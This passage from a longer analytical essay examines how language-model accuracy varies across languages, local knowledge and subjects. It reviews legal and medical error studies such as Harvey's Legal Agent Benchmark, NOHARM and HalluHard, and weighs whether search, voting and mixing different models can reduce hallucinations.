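Differences between human languages are better documented. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in English and 13 other languages. Every model was most accurate in English, and accuracy in the other languages was 3.5 points lower on average. The drop was about 2 points in languages such as German and Chinese, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. The drop in Tamil was larger than the 4.3-point gap between the best and worst models in English, which scored 91.4% and 87.1%.

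Outside English, the models' confidence generally fell less than their accuracy, so they were more overconfident. A user who relies on a model's hedges to spot doubtful answers therefore gets less warning in the languages where errors are more common.

The gap can be much larger for a weaker model. *HealMed* (2026) averaged each model's scores on medical questions across nine languages. The open model with the best average, Qwen3-32B, was 21.7 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six, which included English and Chinese.

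Language and place are different things, since one language may serve twenty countries with different laws. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, separated them with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams in 86 countries. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions into four types:

- The answer is the same everywhere, as in physics.
- The answer depends on the country, like the voting age.
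- The answer is a widely documented fact about a place, such as a major historical event.
- The answer is a fact about a place that appears mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

The table gives accuracy on questions in their original languages, with every language weighted equally.

| Model | Same everywhere | Depends on country | Widely documented | Mainly local sources | All questions |
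|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

On average, these models were 14.5 points less accurate on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. The true difference in knowledge is probably larger, because each question has four options and a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

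### Why the profile is uneven

The most obvious explanation is the amount of text, since models do worse on material that is rare in their training data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) grouped languages by how much text exists in them, and accuracy rose at each step from the least text to the most in all six model families tested. The best models reached almost 99% in the group with the most text. In the group with the least, every model scored between 60% and 69% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

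The results of Romanou and colleagues on local facts support the same conclusion, and they also suggest that large and small models fail for different reasons. Translating a question into English should help if a model has learned the fact but handles the original language poorly. It helped many smaller models. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, rose from 34.7% to 47.0% over all questions. The four models in the table generally did worse in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75.2% to 63.3% on facts from local sources. These four seem to handle the languages well enough but to lack some of the facts, or to recall them better in the language they learned them in. Part of the drop may come from the translations, though, since a local term can lose its meaning in English.

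The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Spanish has plenty of text, but on one set of tasks in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of agents, Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English and 36.9 in Spanish. The intervals around those scores, 47 to 56 and 33 to 41, don't overlap. Its scores in German and French were almost the same as in Spanish.

Extra training text in a neglected field or language doesn't guarantee a better result. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Sarvam 30B, a model trained specially for Indian languages, scored 17 to 28 points below the general model Gemma 4 31B in those languages. It also scored 13.5 points lower in English, so it may be a weaker model overall. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared science-tuned models with general ones on 2,500 scientific concepts from five fields. The science-tuned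 models were less factual overall. Their citations were consistently worse, but their factual precision was worse only in some model families. The quality of the text and the way developers train on it probably matter as much as the quantity.

Models should also make more errors on facts that change quickly, because old versions stay in the training text and may outnumber the new one. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, which covers nine subjects in ten languages, gives some support for this. In every language, both Gemma and Sarvam had their lowest scores on the subjects that depend on procedures and fast-changing facts. But official procedures may be hard for other reasons, such as few people writing about them, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

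A third explanation is that developers can check answers automatically in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning can reward correct work millions of times. Legal advice is harder to check this way. If this difference matters, progress should have been faster in programming than in law or tax. Stanford HAI's figures are broadly consistent with that. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which uses tests to grade programming and system administration tasks, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. On TaxEval v2, the best model in early 2026 scored 77.1%, and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored within three points of that.

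This comparison has two weaknesses. First, TaxEval scores may have stopped rising because some answers in its key are wrong or debatable, as in the physics benchmarks described earlier. Second, scores have also barely risen on MortgageTax, where models extract items such as a parcel number or an annual sum from tax certificates, even though a program could easily check the answers. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 65.9% on it, and the 2026 leader scored 69.4%. Automatic checking may help only if developers train models on that kind of task.

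Performance can also vary between subjects by design. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions. A biologist may therefore get answers from the older model more often than a historian using the same product.

### The case for averages

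Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. In the table from *INCLUDE-2.0*, the four models rank in the same order in every column. The best open model, Gemma 4-31B, also beat all the other open models on every type of question. Choosing between these models by their average would have led to the right choice for all four types. But the average was a poor guide to how often the chosen model would be wrong on a given type, since accuracy differed by 14.5 points between two of them.

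The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry indices, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Below them, the order changed considerably from one industry to another. So an average score probably identifies a clear leader fairly well, but is less useful for choosing between models with similar overall scores.

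Some findings hold in nearly every category. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models false information along with a question and measured how much worse they did. All 18 got worse in chemistry, biomedicine and physics, and 17 got worse in programming. The average was a fair summary in this case, but the researchers had to check each field to know that.

Overall scores are also less noisy. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience launched, 86 models' net scores on its public questions correlated at 0.991 with their scores on its private ones. A score on a topic with 71 questions is far less stable.

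Chance findings are a more serious problem when there are many slices. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 79% on all 42 topics, with 71 questions on each. By luck alone, its lowest topic score will typically be about 68% and its highest about 89%. A reader who didn't expect this would mistake these scores for a real weakness and a real strength. If we compared two equally good models on every topic with the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about two "significant" differences. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 42 independent comparisons, each margin of error must be about 65% wider.

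A very high or low score on one topic is therefore usually too extreme, and the overall average can help correct it. If a model's true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error for one topic is also about 5 points, the best estimate is about halfway between the topic score and the average. A model that scores 79% overall and 60% on one topic probably has a true accuracy of about 70% on that topic. The weakness is then about half its measured size, which is still large enough to take seriously.

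### What a useful report would add

An average score is enough when the user's questions have roughly the same mix as the test, or when one model is clearly better on every kind of question the user cares about. Developers can also use it to check whether a change improved a model overall. But a specialist who wants to know how often a model will be wrong in one subject needs more than the average.

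A report should give the score for each slice of the test with its margin of error, as *OmnilingualGAIA2* does for languages. It should also name the worst slice. Because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance, the testers should measure that slice again with new questions before they call it a weakness. It also helps to choose the slices in advance, since anyone who keeps dividing a test into smaller groups will eventually find one with a very low score.

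Measuring each slice precisely takes many questions. Measuring a score near 50% to within 3 points takes about 1,070, so doing this for all 42 topics in AA-Omniscience would take about 45,000, or 15 times as many as it now has. Some published slices are much smaller. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, has only five tasks in each of its 24 areas of law. Testers with a limited budget could report fewer, larger slices.

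If a report gives a score for each type of question, readers can weight the scores to match their own use. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 74.5% on *INCLUDE-2.0*, but a local museum might ask 70% of its questions about facts from local sources and 30% about science. The model's expected accuracy would then be 0.7 × 67.0% + 0.3 × 77.0%, or 70.0%. Even this is a rough estimate, because the museum's questions may be harder or easier than exam questions on the same subjects.

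Users can also test models on their own past questions, and they need only a few if the difference between the models is large. On 30 legal questions with known answers, model A from the example above would make about 12 errors and model B one or two. That is enough to show the lawyer that B is the better choice, but 30 questions are far too few to show that B is reliable.

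## Errors in legal and medical work

Lawyers and doctors already rely on language models a good deal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. Law and medicine are useful for testing whether a model with a high overall score can still fail an expert, because their questions differ from those in a general quiz in more than subject.

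A lawyer is more likely to ask a chatbot how one appeal court treated one kind of contract, perhaps in a case that hardly anyone has written about, than to ask what negligence is. Such details are similar to the arbitrary facts discussed earlier, which a model can't infer from other facts. Omissions can also cause harm. If a memo accurately describes only seven of a company's eight risky contracts, every sentence in it is true, but the client may still lose money on the eighth.

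Errors vary greatly in how much harm they do, from a wrong page number to a wrong drug dose. Many are hard to spot. For example, a citation to an invented case has two parties, a volume, a page and a year, just like a real one.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers responded to invented cases by connecting language models to their databases, so that the models could retrieve real documents before answering. Some people expected this to stop hallucinations, and Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on leading commercial products in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote over 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Some questions were about legal doctrine, the holdings of cases or material from the bar exam, and others depended on a particular jurisdiction or date.

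The products made fewer errors than general-purpose models like GPT-4, but still made many. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more than 34% of the time. The journal version gives a range of 17% to 33%, as cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At a 17% error rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one incorrect answer.

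Those products date from 2024, and later tests have better results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested legal research with 200 questions about US law, which law firms supplied along with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. The three specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but averaged 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. On LegalBench, an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best model scored 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026).

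The three tests used different questions and scoring, so the figures don't form a trend. In *VLAIR*, scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. This weakness fits the pattern of errors on rare and exact details. On a question that required a survey of all 50 states' laws, one product timed out and another summarised a secondary source without looking up the states' own laws.

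### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known evidence of legal errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It records decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, usually a fake citation. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

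The list has grown quickly. In the table below, the two totals for 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the June 2026 total from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the October total from Vaquill (2026), a legal software company that checked the list that month.

| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Cases added per day since the previous date |
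|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The rate of additions nearly doubled after 2025 and then stayed at about five a day.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases would be 2% of about 109,000 such filings, but only 0.02% of 10.9 million. A case gets onto the list only if a model invented something, a person filed it without checking properly, somebody noticed, and a court wrote about it. A change in any of these could make the list grow faster or slower, so the number of cases could rise while models improve, simply because more people use them.

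eDiscovery Today considers whether courts have just become better at spotting fakes, and asks why, in that case, nobody has found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is not a strong argument. Judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them, and hardly anyone has a reason to go back through old ones.

Fake citations are easy to check because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists. According to UNC Law Library, one US state recently changed its court rules to require anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited". It takes longer to check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

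### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Most legal work consists of producing documents, and a single document can contain dozens of mistakes. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, released the Legal Agent Benchmark to test this kind of work. ClawdBytes (2026), a news summary, describes one of its tasks. A fictional buyer is acquiring Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million, and the agent must find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect. The data room contains eight important contracts, along with annual reports, pay plans and other documents that may or may not matter. Task instructions average only 50 words, like a request from a partner to a junior lawyer, so the agent must work out which documents to read.

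Graders mark the Crestview report against 57 yes-or-no criteria, which cover nine legal issues planted in the documents. A task counts as complete only if the report meets every criterion.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes the current version, in which a task also gets no credit if the deliverable contains any material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The company added this rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly influence which of two thorough documents lawyers prefer.

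One language model lists possible false statements in the deliverable and quotes the evidence. A second rechecks each one and dismisses any that were flagged wrongly. They look for statements that contradict the source documents, content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it, and claims about the matter that have no basis in the record. They do not check citations to cases or statutes, so the benchmark does not detect invented cases like those on Charlotin's list, and a deliverable that cites one could pass.

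In early December 2026 the top score was 20.8%, achieved by Astra for Law 6.2 (Max), an OpenAI system that combines the company's general model with settings, tools and context for legal work. The same system met 94.4% of all criteria. The score is much lower because a task counts as complete only if every criterion is met. The median task has 55 criteria, so a system that meets 94.4% of them misses about three per task. If the misses were independent, it would complete only about 4% of tasks (0.944^55). It completes more because its misses are concentrated in some tasks, while others have none.

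Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the leading models, but scored only 8.9%. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. At that rate, Astra for Law had three or four in the whole test, so the rule penalizing hallucinations can have lowered its score by at most about 3 points.

Artificial Analysis doesn't give each model's score without the hallucination rule. The nearest comparison is Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses Harvey's 120 private tasks and all-or-nothing grading but doesn't have that rule.

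| Model | Tasks completed, no hallucination rule (Vals AI) | Score with the rule (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-lowest score of the six without the rule and the highest with it. The four models whose scores were much lower with the rule all had many more material hallucinations. Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of results, even though the pattern looks like the effect of the rule, because the tools, the judges and other details differ. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored higher with the rule, which the rule itself can't have caused.

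The results also call for caution because OpenAI's models had by far the fewest hallucinations, and the model that checked for them, GPT-6 Sol, is also from OpenAI. A checker might miss the kinds of mistakes that related models make. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one, though, and the gap between 0.03 and 1.68 seems too large for such a bias to explain fully.

The results support the idea of domain weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge discussed earlier, but its best entry on the legal leaderboard ranks thirteenth. Progress is harder to judge because the scores from the legal benchmark's launch in July 2026 came from an earlier set of tasks and criteria, with no hallucination rule. At launch, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey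 LAB-AA* (2026).

The system failed about four-fifths of the tasks, for a score of 20.8%, but a failed document can still be useful. Missing a single criterion fails the task, and the criteria cover formatting as well as facts and financial exposure. The leaderboard lists only models, so it doesn't show whether the system is worse than a junior lawyer. A lawyer who knew which three of the 55 criteria a report had missed could probably fix it quickly, but she might have to read most of the documents herself to find out.

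### Harmful advice and missing advice

Harvey's grading counts every miss equally, which would make little sense in medicine. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NOHARM that weights errors by the harm they could do. Its cases come from real questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The team changed details to protect patients' identities and chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology and neurology.

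For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. There were 4,249 actions in total. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each one from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

| Rating of the action | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
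| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

In the study, an error of omission means leaving out a needed action, and an error of commission means recommending a harmful one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

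A system's overall score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the system's recommendations that the physicians thought appropriate, so harmful advice lowers it. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended, so omissions lower it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weights can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose a patient needs one vital action, rated 9, and ten minor actions, rated 7. A plan with only the ten minor actions covers 91% of the list, while a plan with only the vital one covers 9%. With the weights, the first plan's recall is 29% (10/34) and the second's is 71% (24/34).

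The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of models. The weighted scores are therefore reasonable for comparing systems, but they don't measure the amount of harm, because the weights aren't based on data about how much patients suffered.

Across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

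In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with other drugs given first. Gemini's error is easier for a doctor to notice than a missing urgent test, because the dangerous step is written in the plan.

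The remedies discussed so far also do the least to prevent omissions. A model can say "I don't know" when asked a question it can't answer, but that doesn't help when it leaves out a necessary test. General models scored higher when the prompt told them to be thorough, but the clinical tools scored lower.

The researchers acknowledge that their automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the missing actions concerned advice to the patient or follow-up appointments. The rates are based on the assumption that a doctor treats the answer as complete and applies it as written, so they are not forecasts of how many patients would be harmed.

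The grader's judgments otherwise seem sound, because its task was narrow. Language models can disagree badly when they only score answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between such scores was about 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In NOHARM the grader only has to match each recommendation to the physicians' list. Its agreement with physicians on that task was 0.80, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another, 0.78.

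The team also tested the models on 1,000 variations of the cases that added or changed details specialists had judged irrelevant, such as an item of medical history. Every model did worse on these. A patient could therefore get worse advice because of an irrelevant detail in their record.

NOHARM covers questions from doctors, who are more likely than patients to notice that something is missing from an answer. In a physician-led evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

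### The worst of several answers

An average can also hide variation between answers to the same patient. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It can be scored by worst-of-*k*, in which the model answers each question *k* times and only its lowest score counts. This resembles pass^*k*, the share of questions that a model gets right in all *k* attempts, but it gives partial credit.

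Suppose one model always scores 74%. Another scores 80% on nine answers in ten and 20% on the rest, so it also averages 74%. In 16 attempts, the second model has an 81% chance of giving at least one bad answer. The lowest of its 16 scores would therefore average 0.81 × 20% + 0.19 × 80%, or about 31%, compared with 74% for the first model. If 16 patients each asked the second model the same question, one or two would typically get a bad answer and have no way of knowing that the others had got a better one.

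Published results for current models mostly don't include a worst-of-n score, which is the lowest score among repeated answers to the same question. Artificial Analysis runs each HealthBench conversation only once, so its results can't show how much a model's answers vary. It runs each of the 525 conversations in a newer test, HealthBench Professional, four times, which is enough to calculate a worst-of-4 score, but its methodology describes only an ordinary rubric score adjusted for length. A hospital that wanted to know how bad the occasional answer is would have to repeat the questions itself.

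### Whether professionals catch the errors

Companies that sell these systems usually expect a professional to check the output. This protects clients and patients only if the professional notices the errors. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. They argue that greater accuracy can make this bias worse, since people come to trust a system that is nearly always right. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in 50 answers may read the next one less carefully.

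Charlotin's list shows that checking sometimes fails. According to Vals AI, by October 2025 there were more than 370 reported cases worldwide of legal practitioners submitting AI-assisted work that contained fake citations or incorrect analysis. Those practitioners could have looked up the citations, but evidently a legal education doesn't guarantee that they will. The list doesn't show how many other lawyers found a fake citation and deleted it.

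Wu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on how doctors use AI advice. In it, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat assistant running on GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied between physicians.

Physicians wrote better plans on average when they had access to AI. Their main failure in using it was leaving out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 suggested, rather than trusting it blindly. When they used a chat assistant at all, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had adopted all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4 had suggested, so the physicians must have added some useful actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

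The experiment doesn't show how often physicians would accept wrong advice, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the assistant's answers. It also doesn't show whether specialists would catch more errors than generalists, since all the participants were generalists. To find out, researchers would have to mix known errors, including omissions, into otherwise good advice and compare readers with different levels of expertise.

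*VLAIR* offers one small sign that expertise helps. One question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction, and the lawyers noticed and answered under the correct law, as did three of the four AI products. But a single question is very weak evidence, and the lawyers were answering it themselves rather than reviewing an answer that already looked finished.

### The human alternative

Some people think it is unfair to demand perfection from a language model when lawyers and doctors make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues ask, "compared with what?" Because a patient may wait months for a specialist or never see one, they scored a hypothetical plan of doing nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

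The leading language models working alone scored higher than physicians who used AI, and physicians without AI scored lowest. In law, *VLAIR* compared AI products with lawyers from a US firm, who had up to two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%, and every product beat the lawyers on all three.

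*VLAIR* also reports that the AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average. Where the lawyers scored higher, they did so by 9 points. These margins would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, not the 5 to 9 in the main results, so the study must have calculated them on a different basis. The main results are safer to use, though even they may favour AI somewhat, since vendors could withdraw their products before publication.

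Both studies may also underrate the professionals, because both reward completeness. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks by writing short, direct answers that left out parts of the reference answer. Doctors may likewise have left out follow-up advice that they would routinely give, although their instructions asked for it. In addition, the list of actions in NOHARM came from language models, so a doctor's plan got no credit for any sensible action that no model had proposed.

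The lawyers had a lower average score than the AI products but fewer zeros. Some of the products' zeros may reflect technical faults or missing documents, and such failures are at least obvious. Still, a client who can't risk a complete failure might reasonably prefer a lawyer. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks they had an advantage where the work called for context or judgment.

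Human performance is the right standard for deciding whether to use a model, and current models often meet it on these tests. But a model and a person with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. A law firm knows roughly which mistakes its junior lawyers make and has designed its reviews to catch them. It has less experience with a model that writes an otherwise flawless 40-page report but attributes to one contract a clause that isn't there. And if thousands of doctors use the same model, a systematic error can affect all of their patients, whereas individual doctors' mistakes are more varied.

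The comparison also leaves out the option of using a physician and the model together. In the NOHARM experiment, the best plans would have come from combining the physician's ideas with the model's. For a patient with access to a good doctor, the relevant comparison is therefore between the model alone and a doctor who uses it well. For a patient with no access to a doctor, the 37% for doing nothing is a more realistic comparison.

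## Search, checking and repeated answers

A doctor who reviews a model's advice is a safeguard outside the model. Developers can add others by connecting the model to a search engine, asking it the same question several times, or having a second program check each answer before the user sees it. If these safeguards were good enough, the model's own error rate would hardly matter.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points to an encouraging precedent in computing: computers lose and flip single bits all the time, but error correction lets people treat them as if they didn't. The simplest method stores each bit three times and takes the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, at least two of the three will flip only about three times in a trillion.

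The method works because a flip in one copy doesn't make a flip in another more likely, and because comparing the copies doesn't require knowing what the data mean. Language models often fail the first condition, since some of their errors recur every time they answer the same question. Many questions also have no simple test of whether an answer is right.

### What search can fix

Search lets a model look up arbitrary facts it never learned, and it works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. Without search, OpenAI's smaller models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly, though search may not explain the whole gain because the models differ. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so the test can't show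 much further improvement.

Search tools also helped in a Google benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The article cautions that journalists work with messier material than the benchmark's, and under time pressure.

To answer from the web, a system has to decide to search, find a suitable page, read it, report its contents and cite it. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 90% of the time.

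A model that decides when to search has to recognize questions it can't answer without searching. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves some traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If the same traces influence the decision to search, a model may skip the search on the questions that need it. A developer can prevent this by making the system search every time, which is slower and costs more.

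A search can fail because no page has the fact or because the question is faulty. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which six models with search tools answered questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. According to the article, a mistaken name in the question makes a correct answer difficult, and the system may retrieve a document that lacks the necessary facts. Even with the right document, a model may fail to extract the facts if its training included too little of the document's language.

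File formats can also limit what a model can read. Fan and colleagues report that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models they tested couldn't open from search results. Such a model may have only the abstract when a user asks about a detail in the body of the paper.

Errors about what a source says are harder to notice. In one example from HalluHard, a response described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation was correct, but according to the paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

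### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard tests longer conversations in which the model has to cite its sources. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). Another language model generates the user's two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

For the first three subjects, a program extracts factual claims from the answers, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or the source doesn't support the claim. This includes true claims with bad citations, so these figures are higher than the rate of false statements. For programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

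To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
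| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search clearly reduced hallucinations overall. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose slightly in law and Opus's rose slightly in programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The text on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2.

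These rates don't describe everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard. Half of the research questions are about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Newer models have replaced both of these and may do considerably better, since GPT-5.2 without reasoning already had a lower average than GPT-5 (58.8% against 71.8%). But the results show which part of the problem search solves. The next table gives the two kinds of failure for research questions.

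| Model | Faulty reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still made claims that its sources didn't support. As the previous section described, legal research tools also draw on real documents and still get the law wrong.

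Opus probably did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it cited different sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and summarise correctly, but a researcher may need detail that only the paper contains.

Follow-up questions raised the error rate in the three subjects with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, apparently because the model relies on its own earlier text. In programming, the error rate fell because follow-up questions tended to narrow the task.

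### What voting removes

Majority voting applies the three-copies method to answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong. The chance of exactly two wrong answers is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance of three is 0.1³, or 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%.

Now suppose that the model also gets 2% of questions wrong every time. Voting can't help with those.

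| Answers per question | Error rate with independent 10% errors | Error rate if 2% of questions always go wrong as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

As the number of answers grows, the error rate in the last column approaches 2% but never falls below it. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found this kind of lower limit in arithmetic tests of small models, where a few particular numbers caused most of the failures that remained after voting.

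Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. A program can easily check whether two dates match, but two good legal memos will usually be worded differently even when they give the same advice. A language model could judge whether the advice is the same, but that judgment could also be wrong.

Even when voting can't find the right answer, disagreement between the answers can show that the model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A system that detected the disagreement could have declined to answer.

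### Using different models

If one model always makes the same mistake, a developer might ask three models from different companies. Suppose each model always gets 2% of questions wrong, and the questions one model misses are unrelated to those the others miss. At least two of the three will then be wrong on only about 0.12% of questions. If all three fail on the same questions, the rate stays at 2%.

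Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. (This is a different Kim from the one at Carnegie Mellon.) They used one leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another where 349 models answered 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

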